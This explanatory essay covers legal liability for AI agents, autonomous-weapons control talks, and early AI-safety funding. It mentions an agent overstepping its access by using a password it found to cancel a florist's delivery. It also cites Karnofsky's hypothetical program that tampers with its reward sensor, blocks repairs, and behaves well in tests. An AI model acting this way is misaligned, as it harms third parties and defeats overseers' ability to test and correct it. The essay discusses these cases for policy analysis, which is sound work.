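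To win a negligence claim, the florist has to prove that the merchant or the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this led to a foreseeable kind of harm. She has a good case if the merchant left passwords unsecured, or if the developer skipped a test that its competitors run. If both were careful, she loses. The developer may also argue that whatever the agent learned after the sale was a "superseding cause", an intervening event that relieves the original party of responsibility. Scherer thought that courts might accept this argument and leave some victims without compensation. But courts generally ask whether the type of harm was foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events. Once developers know that agents sometimes use access nobody meant them to have, a stolen delivery slot is harder to call unforeseeable, so this part of Asaro's problem shrinks as experience with agents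 grows.

Proof is a more lasting obstacle, because the florist can't see inside the agent and the agent's parts may come from many places. Scherer found that nine people made nineteen changes to one free machine-learning library on a single day in April 2015. The nine included users in Switzerland, France, the United States and India.

Under product liability law in the United States, a company that sells a defective product is liable for the harm it causes even if the company was careful. The florist would have to prove a defect, but not carelessness. For a faulty design, many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative would have prevented the harm, which raises many of the same questions about care. She could say that the agent should have asked permission before using a password it had found. The developer could reply that its software is a service and not a product, a point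 on which courts have differed. It helps the florist's claim that her flowers rotted, because that is property damage. If she had lost only sales, American courts would usually have refused the claim, because tort law mostly does not cover purely financial losses between strangers. Much of the harm that software agents do is purely financial.

Under **strict liability**, the owner of an escaped tiger pays for any harm it does, however good the cage was. If the same rule applied to AI agents, the florist would only have to show that the agent caused her loss. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the merchant or the developer counts as the keeper. Some roboticists have suggested treating some machines as wild animals and others as domesticated, but Asaro asked how anyone would know whether a machine that can change itself was still domesticated.

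Asaro also worried that strict liability would slow the adoption of useful systems and leave the market to large companies. According to Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Peter Asaro*, Volvo intended to accept full responsibility for accidents involving its self-driving cars, which fits that prediction because a small firm could not afford to make the same promise. Asaro expected a similar effect from joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect the whole sum from any one of the responsible parties. Because the richest party would usually pay, he expected manufacturers to stop customers from modifying their products, which would hurt hobbyists and open-source developers. These are real drawbacks, but they are not a complete argument against strict liability, because other people subsidise a business that can't afford to pay for the damage it does.

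**Agency law.** If a human employee had cancelled the florist's delivery to get the wine moved, the merchant would probably have had to pay, however careful he had been, because employers are liable for what employees do in the course of their work. In Asaro's example, an employer pays when its delivery driver hits a parked car on the usual route, but not when the driver has taken the van to visit a friend. The AI agent was doing the merchant's errand, so the comparison favours the florist. However, the rule normally requires that the employee committed a legal wrong, and a program can't commit one because it owes nobody a duty of care. Under American law a program is a tool and not an "agent" in the legal sense, whatever its developer calls it. The law is clearer about contracts. Since 1999, a uniform act that nearly all the states have adopted has allowed programs to make binding agreements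 without a person reviewing them. The merchant would therefore have to pay for anything the agent ordered, but the florist has no contract with him.

**Legal personhood.** The florist could sue the agent itself if the law treated it as a person, as it does a company. This would help her only if the agent could pay. Solum (1992), in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, suggested that an AI with no assets could still carry liability insurance, perhaps more cheaply than a human. Asaro questioned whether the defendant would be one running copy of the program or all of them.

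Scherer (2016), in *Digital Analogues (Part 2)*, presented the company as a possible model. Because shareholders can lose only what they have invested, people became willing to finance large and risky ventures. Scherer thought a similar limit might one day encourage developers to build systems that learn, since ordinary product liability gives them a reason to restrict learning. Such a limit would make the florist worse off than she is today unless the law also required each agent to hold enough money or insurance to pay her.

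### What the project published

Asaro had promised a "book-length publication" with recommendations for policymakers. By September 2016, Kumar could list one paper, three presentations and six workshops or conferences. *Regulation and the Liability Problem for Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Asaro, 2017), a set of slides on the project from January 2017, listed five papers, two of them from 2011 and 2012, before the institute existed. The New School's staff profile, *Peter Asaro*, describes the project as complete but lists no book from it. According to the profile, he is writing a book on robotics and its social and ethical issues, which may be the promised one. The articles listed from 2019 are about predictive policing, autonomous weapons and the idea of an AI arms race.

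Asaro presented his short 2016 paper as a first step. He rejected a ban on autonomous agents, a policy of letting victims bear their own losses, and strict liability. He proposed rethinking agency, causation and responsibility instead, and acknowledged that it was not yet clear how this would work. The paper is a useful description of the problem, but it would not help a judge decide the florist's case.

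The donors' concern about superintelligence had little influence on Asaro's work. His abstract referred to systems that "supersede current capabilities", nearly the wording of the institute's call for proposals, but his examples were self-driving cars and shopping programs, including one that bought illegal goods online as part of an art project. In an email quoted in Stanford CIS's *Elon Musk Hopes These Researchers Can Save Us from Superintelligent AI*, he wrote that most people fear AIs that turn against us, whereas real ones would be "largely indifferent to us" and could do great harm if badly designed. Bostrom's paperclip machine is dangerous for the same reason, but Asaro's argument does not depend on the machine being highly intelligent. He had published on the legal treatment of robots in 2011, so the grant paid an established scholar to continue his existing work.

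### The scholarship that came first

Other lawyers had studied the subject for decades without this money. In a 1992 article, Solum asked whether a program could serve as a trustee, who manages property for someone else's benefit. He imagined a program that first helps a human trustee, then makes the investment decisions, and finally replaces the human because it is cheaper and doesn't embezzle.

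One objection was that nobody could punish an AI trustee. Solum answered that deterrence is pointless for a program that is incapable of stealing, though he admitted that this answer is less satisfying if punishment is also meant to give wrongdoers what they deserve. He had more trouble with the objection that programs lack judgement. In a standard legal illustration, a trustee is instructed to buy bonds of the Imperial Russian government. A sensible person would stop after the revolution, but a program might keep buying because the prices were low. Solum concluded that an AI would have to cope with new situations, questions of fairness and lawsuits before the law should let it serve as a trustee.

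Solum also considered the fear that AIs might become smarter than people and take over if they had rights. He called this the "paranoid anthropocentric" argument and found it hard to take seriously. If the danger were real, he wrote, the solution would be not to create such machines. His reply is sound as a point about legal rights, since refusing to call a dangerous machine a person does not make it safe. But it leaves open who would stop people from building one.

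By 2012 the field had an annual conference, We Robot. According to *A short history of We Robot, 2026 edition* (2026), Michael Froomkin, Ryan Calo and Ian Kerr founded it so that lawyers and engineers could think early about conflicts over robots. The programme of the first meeting, University of Miami School of Law's *We Robot 2012* (2012), lists a session on liability and remarks by a sponsor, a media executive who sat on the university's board. Asaro presented a paper on police robots at the conference in 2016.

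Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, published the field's best-known article in June 2015, a month before the Future of Life Institute announced its grants. He argued that robots would unsettle the law much as the internet had. *Robotics and the law* (2015), from the University of Washington, reported that he dismissed images of Terminators and mutinous computers early on. The Yale law professor Jack Balkin replied in *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015), calling the behaviour of robots and AI "emergent" because people may be unable to predict it. Balkin thought the first problem was how to divide rights and responsibilities among the people involved. Both men had described the unpredictability part of Asaro's problem before his project began.

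Of these papers, only Scherer's drew heavily on the literature about superintelligence. He cited Bostrom's book and a research agenda from MIRI, and he thanked Luke Muehlhauser and Daniel Dewey for comments on his drafts. He distinguished a loss of "local" control, when the people responsible for a system can no longer control it, from a loss of "general" control, when nobody can. He added that readers can doubt the existential scenarios and still see that control will become harder. He acknowledged advice but no grant, so the concern seems to have reached him through books and people rather than funding.

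Scherer proposed a new agency that would certify AI systems as safe. Victims of a certified system would have to prove negligence, and a public fund would pay if everyone responsible was insolvent. Anyone who sold an uncertified system would be strictly liable, jointly with everyone else in the supply chain. Certification would be voluntary, but developers would have a financial reason to seek it.

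The scheme would help the florist either way, because she would have a simpler case if the agent was uncertified and a fund would back her claim if it was certified. Its weak point is the inspection. Scherer wanted applicants to hand over their complete source code and test results, but the code of a modern AI model reveals little about what the model will do, because that depends on billions of numbers set during training. The agency would therefore have to rely mostly on tests, and no test had revealed the behaviour that led to the florist's loss.

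### Electronic personality in Europe

The idea of suing the machine came closest to official acceptance in the European Parliament. Its legal affairs committee, led on this subject by Mady Delvaux of Luxembourg, drafted a report on robots and civil law in 2016. According to one recital in the draft, AI might surpass human intellectual capacity within a few decades and so threaten humanity's control over AI, and perhaps its survival. Parliament adopted the resolution in February 2017, by 396 votes to 123 with 85 abstentions. By then, members had removed the threat and the timeframe of a few decades, and the recital mentioned only a possibility that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term.

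The European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to "explore, analyse and consider" several solutions, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and a register of robots (discussed in Kurki, 2019, *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*). The last option was to give the most sophisticated autonomous robots a special legal status "in the long run", as "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. The press focused on this option, although Parliament had only asked the Commission to consider it.

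In April 2018, more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics published an open letter to the European Commission opposing legal personhood for robots. They wrote that the idea overestimated what even the most advanced robots could do and was influenced too much by science fiction. They also rejected each legal model for it. They argued that treating a robot like a human being would imply giving it human rights, such as the right to dignity, and that companies and trusts have people who act and decide for them, which a robot would not. Solum had addressed the point about trusts in 1992, when he asked whether the human who steps in during a crisis is the real trustee. He thought not, if the program does the work for years and the human never has to step in.

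Their practical objection, that electronic personality would let manufacturers shift responsibility onto a machine, was stronger. A robot has no money unless someone gives it some. If the owner has to fund or insure the robot, lawmakers could instead require the owner to insure against the damage, and the robot's personhood would add nothing. The Commission never proposed electronic personality. An expert group it appointed found the status unnecessary in 2019, and Parliament itself took the same view in 2020.

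### The AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make suing easier by reducing the burden of proof. Courts would be able to order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The directive also included a rebuttable presumption, which holds until the defendant disproves it. If the florist showed that the developer had broken a duty of care, that this had probably influenced what the agent did, and that the agent's action had caused her loss, the court could presume that the breach had caused the action. She would not have to reconstruct the agent's internal workings. For systems outside the high-risk category, the presumption would apply only where the court found proof excessively difficult.

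Industry groups argued that the directive would duplicate other rules, and governments did not agree on a text. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so that October.

The EU did adopt a revised Product Liability Directive, which member countries must apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI, and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if nobody proves they were careless. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider the product's ability to keep learning after it is sold. Manufacturers also remain responsible for updates under their control. These rules address Asaro's worry about learning systems quite directly.

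The directive would not help the florist. It covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data, but not purely financial losses or damage to property used only for business. The abandoned directive would have helped with both kinds of claim where national law allowed them. The EU has therefore strengthened the legal position of people injured by robots, but businesses that lose money because of a software agent still depend on 27 sets of national rules.

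### Harm too large for anyone to pay

All these rules assume that somebody can pay. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University in New York, starts from disasters so large that they would bankrupt the developer and its insurers, or destroy society, including its courts. Unlike Asaro or Calo, Weil centred his legal argument on catastrophe from advanced AI. He is affiliated with one of the donor-funded legal institutes that now work on frontier AI.

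Imagine a developer worth $100 billion whose new system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 trillion divided by 10,000, or $1 billion. But the developer can't lose more than the $100 billion it has, so its expected liability is only $10 million. Now suppose that a safety measure costing $50 million would halve the risk. It would spare society $500 million of expected harm but save the developer only $5 million, so a developer that cared only about profit would not pay for it. Strict liability does not change this result, because the developer's wealth still limits what it can pay. A richer developer has more to lose:

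| Developer's worth | Expected liability | Share of the $1 billion expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $100,000 | 0.01% |
| $100 billion | $10 million | 1% |
| $1 trillion | $100 million | 10% |

Weil proposed charging for the large risk when a smaller accident reveals it. Courts sometimes award punitive damages on top of compensation, normally to punish malicious or reckless behaviour. Weil would allow them without such behaviour when an accident is connected with a risk too large to insure. He would also apply strict liability to training and deploying advanced AI, treating them as abnormally dangerous activities like blasting with explosives, and he would have lawmakers require insurance.

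In the example, the developer does not pay for $990 million of the expected harm. Suppose it can also expect ten smaller accidents, each causing $1 million of damage through the kind of failure that might cause the catastrophe. Punitive damages of $99 million in each case would make up the difference. If the safety measure halved both the number of small accidents and the large risk, it would now save the developer about $505 million, well above its $50 million cost. The developer would also decide which safety measure to use, which is an advantage over regulation because the developer knows its own systems best.

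Weil's proposal depends on warning accidents happening. A system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to do enormous damage may provide none, and people who worry about superintelligence fear this case most. A developer might also prevent the small accidents without reducing the underlying danger. To address this second problem, Weil proposed awarding the largest damages in cases where preventing the accident would also have done most to reduce the catastrophic risk. That is the right principle, but to apply it, courts would need to know how preventing a particular accident would have affected that risk.

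They would also need the probability. If the probability is 1 in a million instead of 1 in 10,000, the damages in the example should total about $10 million. If it is 1 in 100, they should total $99 billion, almost everything the developer owns. Experts disagree about AI risk by at least this much. Scherer warned that lawyers with enough money can find a qualified expert to support nearly any position, and a jury would have to choose between two such experts.

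American constitutional law is a further obstacle. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be acceptable, and the awards in the example are 99 times the compensation. At nine to one, the ten accidents would bring in $90 million in punitive damages, about a tenth of what the theory requires. The court has sometimes compared punitive damages with the harm that might have happened, which gives Weil's argument some support. But in 2007 it held that juries may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit, and that would exclude nearly everyone a catastrophe would affect.

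Others object that heavy liability would discourage useful work, because developers capture only part of the benefit of their products but would pay for all of the risk. That is a fair concern for an AI system that discovers medicines, for instance, but it is a better argument for subsidizing valuable research than for letting developers ignore a risk to everyone else. Foreign competition is a harder problem, and Weil's proposal can't solve it alone, because some competitors are outside the reach of American courts. The proposal's most practical part may be the insurance requirement, since insurers would demand safety measures before anything went wrong, though no insurer could cover a $10 trillion loss either.

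### AI agents and the law in late 2026

Asaro feared that defendants would blame the machine and say nobody else was responsible, but that defence has had little success. In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot told him. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal said this amounted to suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. It rejected the argument and, using only the ordinary law on careless statements, ordered the airline to pay about C$812.

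California has written the same answer into a statute. Since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation, foreseeability and the share of blame. In California, the florist would therefore not have to rebut the claim that the agent alone was to blame, but she would still have to prove negligence or a defect.

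A bill introduced in Rhode Island in 2025, with Weil's support, would go further by making developers strictly liable when an AI system does something that would be a legal wrong if a person did it, and that the user neither intended nor could have foreseen. This would fill the gap in agency law without making the machine a legal person, and the florist would have a strong case against the developer under it. That September, senators from both parties introduced a bill in Congress to treat AI systems as products under federal law, which would settle whether they are products or services.

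Idaho prohibited legal personhood for AI in 2022, and Utah did so in 2024. In England and Wales, the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, again raised the possibility of granting it in July 2025, because highly autonomous systems might cause harm for which no person is liable. The Commission described the idea as radical and did not recommend it.

It is now less certain that insurance will cover these claims. Solum proposed insurance because a machine has no money to pay damages, and Asaro pointed out that insurance works only if actuaries can assess the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business cover. If the wine merchant's policy contains one, the florist may win her case and still have to collect from the merchant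 himself rather than his insurer.

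## Human control of autonomous weapons

In the Future of Life Institute's interview *Autonomous Weapons* (2016), Peter Asaro, who was a spokesperson for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, pointed out that international law gives victims of bombs and missiles no way to sue the manufacturers. Instead, the law of war puts duties on the people who plan and order attacks. They must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and take feasible precautions. An autonomous weapon chooses its own targets. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), its operator may not know precisely what it will hit, or when or where. That makes these duties much harder to carry out.

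In 2015 the Future of Life Institute awarded $136,918 to Heather Roff, a scholar of international relations then at the University of Denver, to study how people can keep control of autonomous weapons. Her partner was Article 36, a British non-profit that scrutinises weapons and had helped to found the campaign against them. According to the project summary in *AI Researcher Heather Roff* (Kumar, 2016), she would produce a framework for "meaningful human control" and a free dataset of existing semi-autonomous weapons, and Article 36 would take the results to diplomats. They had done all of this by the end of 2016.

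### What meaningful control requires

Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control", and Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit the group with putting human control at the centre of the debate. The phrase spread partly because nobody had defined it exactly, so governments could support it first and argue about its meaning later. Roff and Richard Moyes, who ran Article 36, tried to define it in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a briefing for UN delegates. They started from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force with no human control at all, and that a person who presses "fire" in response to a computer's prompt, without understanding the situation, is not really in control.

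From there they derived four conditions:

1. The technology is predictable and reliable, fails safely, and lets its operator find out what it is doing and why.
2. The user knows what outcome the attack should achieve, how the weapon works, and what is in the area where it will operate.
3. A person starts the process while that information is still current, and there is some way to intervene in time.
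4. Identifiable people answer for the result, and they know beforehand that they will.

Engineers have to deal with the first condition during design, commanders with the second and third during an attack, and courts and armies with the fourth afterwards.

Roff and Moyes wanted human control over each individual attack. A general's order to defeat the enemy in a province would not be enough, and a weapon would need a new order before each further attack. They inferred this from the Geneva Conventions' first additional protocol, which requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to take precautions. The law does not specify how large an attack can be, so an army that sends ten drones over a region for six hours to destroy any radar they find could call this one attack or ten. Roff and Moyes saw that armies might define "attack" too broadly, and they proposed meaningful human control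 as a safeguard. But because they defined that control in terms of individual attacks, the safeguard needs a separate limit on time and area, which they did not give.

The third condition also has a gap. Roff and Moyes allowed "another system, process, or human" to intervene, and said that "timely" might mean anything from picoseconds to days. A manufacturer could therefore argue that an automatic cut-off meets the condition. They acknowledged that the conditions don't determine where to draw the line and that governments would have to choose.

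### The conditions applied to a missile

In July 2014 a Buk anti-aircraft missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board. Russian-backed separatists had recently shot down several Ukrainian military transports. *Autonomous Weapons Are Already Here*, Popular Science's article on Roff's study, suggested that whoever fired might have mistaken the airliner for another transport. The Buk's homing system is good at finding aircraft but less good at telling an airliner from a large transport.

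A Buk crew picks a target on radar and launches a missile, which then steers itself. This missile mostly met the first condition, since it flew where the crew had aimed it. Control failed on the second condition. By most accounts the launcher was working alone, without the search radar and command post of a full battery, so the crew knew little about what else was in the sky. On the third, the only realistic chance to intervene came before launch, because the flight lasted less than a minute. On the fourth, a Dutch court convicted three men in their absence in 2022 for their part in bringing the launcher to the area, but it did not establish who had fired.

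A person was "in the loop" throughout, as the military puts it, and this did not help. Roff thought the phrase made it harder to think clearly, because the loop might mean one trigger pull or a whole targeting process involving dozens of people. In the Future of Life Institute interview, she proposed asking what task the commander is handing over, how broad it is, and how much the commander knows before starting the machine. For the Buk, these questions suggest practical remedies, such as a display of civilian aircraft signals in every launcher or a rule against firing without the rest of the battery.

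The questions are harder to answer for a weapon like the Israeli Harpy, a drone that circles over an area, sometimes for hours, and dives on any enemy radar it detects. The Harpy may be as predictable as a Buk in the technical sense, but its commander needs to know what will be next to each radar when the drone hits, including radars not yet switched on. Roff and Moyes wrote more generally that a commander is less able to predict the outcome as the area gets wider, the time longer and the surroundings more complicated.

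They were more hopeful about accountability. If armies treat autonomous weapons as tools and not as agents, existing rules on command responsibility can apply. Roff had also compared advanced weapons to the dolphins and other marine mammals that navies use to find mines. Handlers who train or care for these animals badly can be guilty of neglecting their duty. But war crimes usually require intent, and the law of war has no general doctrine of negligence. Asaro described a similar gap in civil law, where strict liability is a realistic way to fill it, but hardly anyone expects armies to accept strict liability.

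### What existing weapons could already do

Roff built the dataset because the same two or three weapons came up at every UN meeting, which made it seem that there was nothing else to worry about. In 2015 the International Committee of the Red Cross asked for better information on what armies already used. She took the five largest arms-exporting countries, listed the main systems their biggest manufacturers had sold, and recorded for each one whether it had certain abilities, usually as a yes or a no. She then combined the answers into three scores between 0 and 1:

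| Score | Abilities it combines | Result for existing "smart" weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Self-mobility | Moving, navigating, homing, staying in an area | High |
| Self-direction | Identifying, distinguishing, ranking and acquiring targets | High |
| Self-determination | Deciding to engage, sharing information, setting or changing goals, learning | Low or absent in nearly all |

If all four mobility abilities counted equally, for instance, a missile that moves, navigates and homes but can't wait over an area would score 0.75. (Roff's actual weights varied.)

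Kumar counted 284 systems in the dataset in September 2016. Roff and Moyes counted 256 four months later in a project poster, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control* (2017). On the poster, the United States accounts for 31% of the systems, Russia for 27%, and China, Germany and France for 5% each. China's small share probably reflects its secrecy more than the size of its arsenal, because Roff relied on public information.

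Many of the weapons had been in service for decades, and armies had upgraded them one component at a time. Homing came first, in the 1960s. By 2016 the main advances were in communications and target identification, and Roff expected newer systems to get "more things and vaguer tasks". This is evidence that autonomy arrives gradually and that a ban would have to prohibit some existing weapons and allow others. But the second and third conditions depend on how armies use a weapon, and the dataset records only what it can do.

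Roff and Moyes each spoke to Red Cross and UN expert meetings in spring 2016, and in December at an event Canada hosted during a UN conference. Roff published a further paper that month. According to Article 36's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems and meaningful human control* (2016), she concluded that weapons capable of learning would be unacceptable because commanders could not know their likely effects. As with the civilian systems Asaro studied, the argument is strongest for weapons that keep learning in use. The campaign still distributes the April briefing with the dataset, so both reached their intended audience, but it is harder to show that they changed any government's position.

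### The open letter and Wallach's workshops

In July 2015, the same month as the grants, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Stuart Russell presented it at a leading AI conference in Buenos Aires. According to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter (2015), thousands of people signed it, including Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Noam Chomsky, the DeepMind team and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research.

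The letter was about small, cheap machines, such as armed quadcopters that search for people who fit a description, and it excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones. The signatories thought such weapons would be feasible within years. Unlike nuclear weapons, they need no rare materials, so an arms race would make them cheap enough for terrorists and dictators who want to kill an ethnic group. The signatories also feared a public backlash against AI in general. The letter did not mention superintelligence.

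The roboticist Ronald Arkin had argued for years that such weapons might protect civilians better than soldiers do, since a robot does not panic and can hold its fire when shot at. He may be right about a careful army with excellent target recognition, but his argument does not address the main concern in the letter, that people would use the weapons to kill civilians on purpose. The letter's use of the word "offensive" is weaker, because a drone that guards a border can usually also attack across it.

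Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, received $180,000 for three workshops at the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute. Weapons were one of his examples of autonomous systems, along with driverless cars, service robots and surveillance drones. He thought that engineers, lawyers and philosophers working on the control of such machines often did not know about one another's projects, and so repeated work or missed gaps. According to the Future of Life Institute, the workshops were to outline a comprehensive plan for keeping autonomous systems beneficial and to lead to a special report, a journal issue and two public symposia. The workshops were fairly expensive, at $60,000 each, and their value depended on whether participants started projects together afterwards, which cannot be judged from a list of publications.

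### How much superintelligence had to do with it

The campaign and the UN talks were under way before the institute made any grants. Campaigners had been demanding binding rules since 2013, and UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, held a meeting on meaningful human control in May 2014 that Moyes attended. The UN had invited Roff to speak as an expert while she was still at Denver, according to the University of Denver Magazine's *Quick questions*. In her project summary, she called the link between AI and weapons "a pressing issue now". She also liked to cite what British defence officials called the empty hangar problem, the point that nobody expects to open a hangar and find that the aircraft has decided on its own to go to war.

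Other funders also supported related research. Omnia, a University of Pennsylvania magazine, reported that a Pentagon programme had given the political scientist Michael Horowitz $1.04 million, more than seven times Roff's award, to study the effects of autonomous systems. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI was running a project on autonomy in weapons, and its *Mapping development autonomy in weapon systems* (2016) acknowledges funding for the project from Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland. Even without Musk's money, diplomats would probably have had a survey of existing weapons before long. The grant's clearest contribution was to pay an academic and a campaigning organisation to work together quickly.

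Concern about superintelligence therefore explains who funded the work, but not why the subject existed or what Roff found. Her dataset suggests that worries about superintelligence and worries about autonomous weapons concern different abilities. People who fear superintelligence care most about a system's ability to learn and change its goals. Existing weapons scored lowest on the measure that includes these abilities, but a weapon can select and kill the wrong person without them.

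The idea of "meaningful human control" also appeared in AI safety research. In the grant summaries published by the Future of Life Institute, the computer scientist Paul Christiano applied it to software in general. He expected such control to become more limiting and expensive as AI improved, and proposed systems that do what their operator would have done if asked. Campaigners against autonomous weapons hold that the law requires a person to make the judgement, so a machine's accurate guess at that judgement would not be enough.

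Campaigners have treated the Future of Life Institute as an ally without adopting its main fear. Article 36's *Future of Life Institute funding study of meaningful human control* said the institute had called for research to avoid dangerous developments in AI, and noted that its research priorities already included autonomous weapons. In 2018 the institute in turn republished a press release, Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Handful of Countries* (2018), which blamed the United States and Russia, among others, for holding up the talks. Campaigners' language has since moved closer to the donors'. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), one campaigner spoke of "existential dangers", but campaigners' arguments are still about unlawful killings, biased algorithms and the lack of anyone to hold responsible.

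### The UN talks at the end of 2026

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021), Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing negotiations on a treaty on autonomous weapons at the 2021 review conference. In 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross called for such a treaty by 2026.

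A group of government experts finished its preparatory report on 5 September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgement. But Russia and the United States, among others, insisted on changes, and the final version no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, design or development. Those deletions remove nearly all of Roff and Moyes's first condition, so the report says much less about what kind of weapon allows human control.

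By then 76 states supported opening negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. On 29 October the General Assembly, which decides by majority, voted 163 to 5 to call for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges 'action' to rein in 'merciless' autonomous weapons* (2026). Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reported nine abstentions, including China and Iran.

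A large majority for negotiations is not the same as a majority for binding rules, as the positions at the November review conference showed. They come mostly from RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, which drew on reporting by the Guardian:

| State | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama | A binding treaty, agreed within a year |
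| Russia | No new rules, because existing humanitarian law is enough |
| United States | A non-binding instrument, after a process lasting five years |
| Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Turkey | A non-binding agreement |
| China | A binding treaty "when conditions are ripe" |
| Ukraine, Iran | Willing to support a new protocol |

Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had stalled deliberately, while the American delegation looked for wording that everyone could accept. China's position commits it to little, since it can decide for itself when conditions are ripe.

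The conference ended early on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" an instrument within two years, after some delegations refused to accept the word "negotiate". According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the experts may also recommend whether the result should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross committee called it a missed opportunity. The 2021 conference had also told the experts to "elaborate" measures by consensus, but gave them only ten days the next year. The new mandate is firmer because it specifies an instrument and a deadline, but it keeps the veto, and the states that opposed binding rules can oppose them again in 2028.

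Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, complained in the Los Angeles Times article *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) that states had settled for talking "for the 14th year, while these weapons enable atrocities". Activists say armies have already used drones that can strike without human control, in a few places but not yet on a large scale.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate among themselves outside the convention, as other governments did when they banned landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They would avoid the veto but probably lose Russia, the United States and Israel, which have some of the strongest reasons to build the weapons. The best argument for going ahead without them is that a treaty can still make a weapon disreputable among countries that never sign. But that effect can be fragile, as the landmine ban also shows,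 because several European countries that feel threatened by Russia have recently left it (Al-Monitor, 2026).

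## Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, and the growth of the field

The largest donor to AI safety is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from a platform for public grant proposals, it grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures. GiveWell, which Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007, had refused to recommend the field's first organisation. Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna started Good Ventures in 2011. Coefficient Giving's staff choose causes and recommend grants, and Good Ventures pays for most of the grants. Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, about 150 times what the Future of Life Institute awarded in its first round.

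### The decision in 2016

Open Philanthropy compares causes on three criteria. A cause is important if a great deal depends on it, neglected if few others pay for work on it, and tractable if more work would plausibly help. In May 2016, Karnofsky applied these criteria to AI in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and announced that senior staff would spend more time on AI that year than on any other cause.

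His argument about importance started from transformative AI, which he defined as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He put the chance of this within 20 years at 10% or more. He held that number loosely, but was much surer that the chance was above 1%. He expected the results to be good on the whole, but worried that people might misuse the technology or that a capable system might pursue a goal its programmers had not intended. He thought a global catastrophe caused by such a system was unlikely, since people would take precautions. But he believed the stakes were high enough to outweigh the large chance that nothing of the sort would happen by 2036.

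This claim was weaker than the one he had examined in 2012. It did not require a sudden jump to superintelligence or a machine that no one could stop, so a donor could accept it and still doubt most of the Singularity Institute's reasoning.

These risks were considered neglected because only a few organisations worked on them. Most of these organisations had ties to effective altruism and little contact with mainstream machine-learning researchers. Elon Musk, the other large donor, had turned his attention to OpenAI, then a new non-profit laboratory.

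Karnofsky's main doubt had long been whether the problem was tractable. He now gave less weight to his 2012 argument that theory written so far in advance would be useless, because the technology might arrive within 20 years and conversations with researchers had persuaded him that some problems were ready to work on. One of his examples was a program that learns by maximising a reward signal, such as the score in a video game. A more capable program with access to the outside world could get the highest possible reward by tampering with the sensor that reports it and then preventing repairs. The program might behave well in every test because it had not yet learned enough to find this strategy.

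To test his view, Open Philanthropy asked 35 AI researchers for confidential conversations and spoke with 25. It found fewer strong sceptics than it had expected and became slightly more confident in the view. The sample was skewed because a few prominent researchers whom the staff thought were likely to be sceptical declined to talk. Most of the researchers it spoke with had not spent much time on the question.

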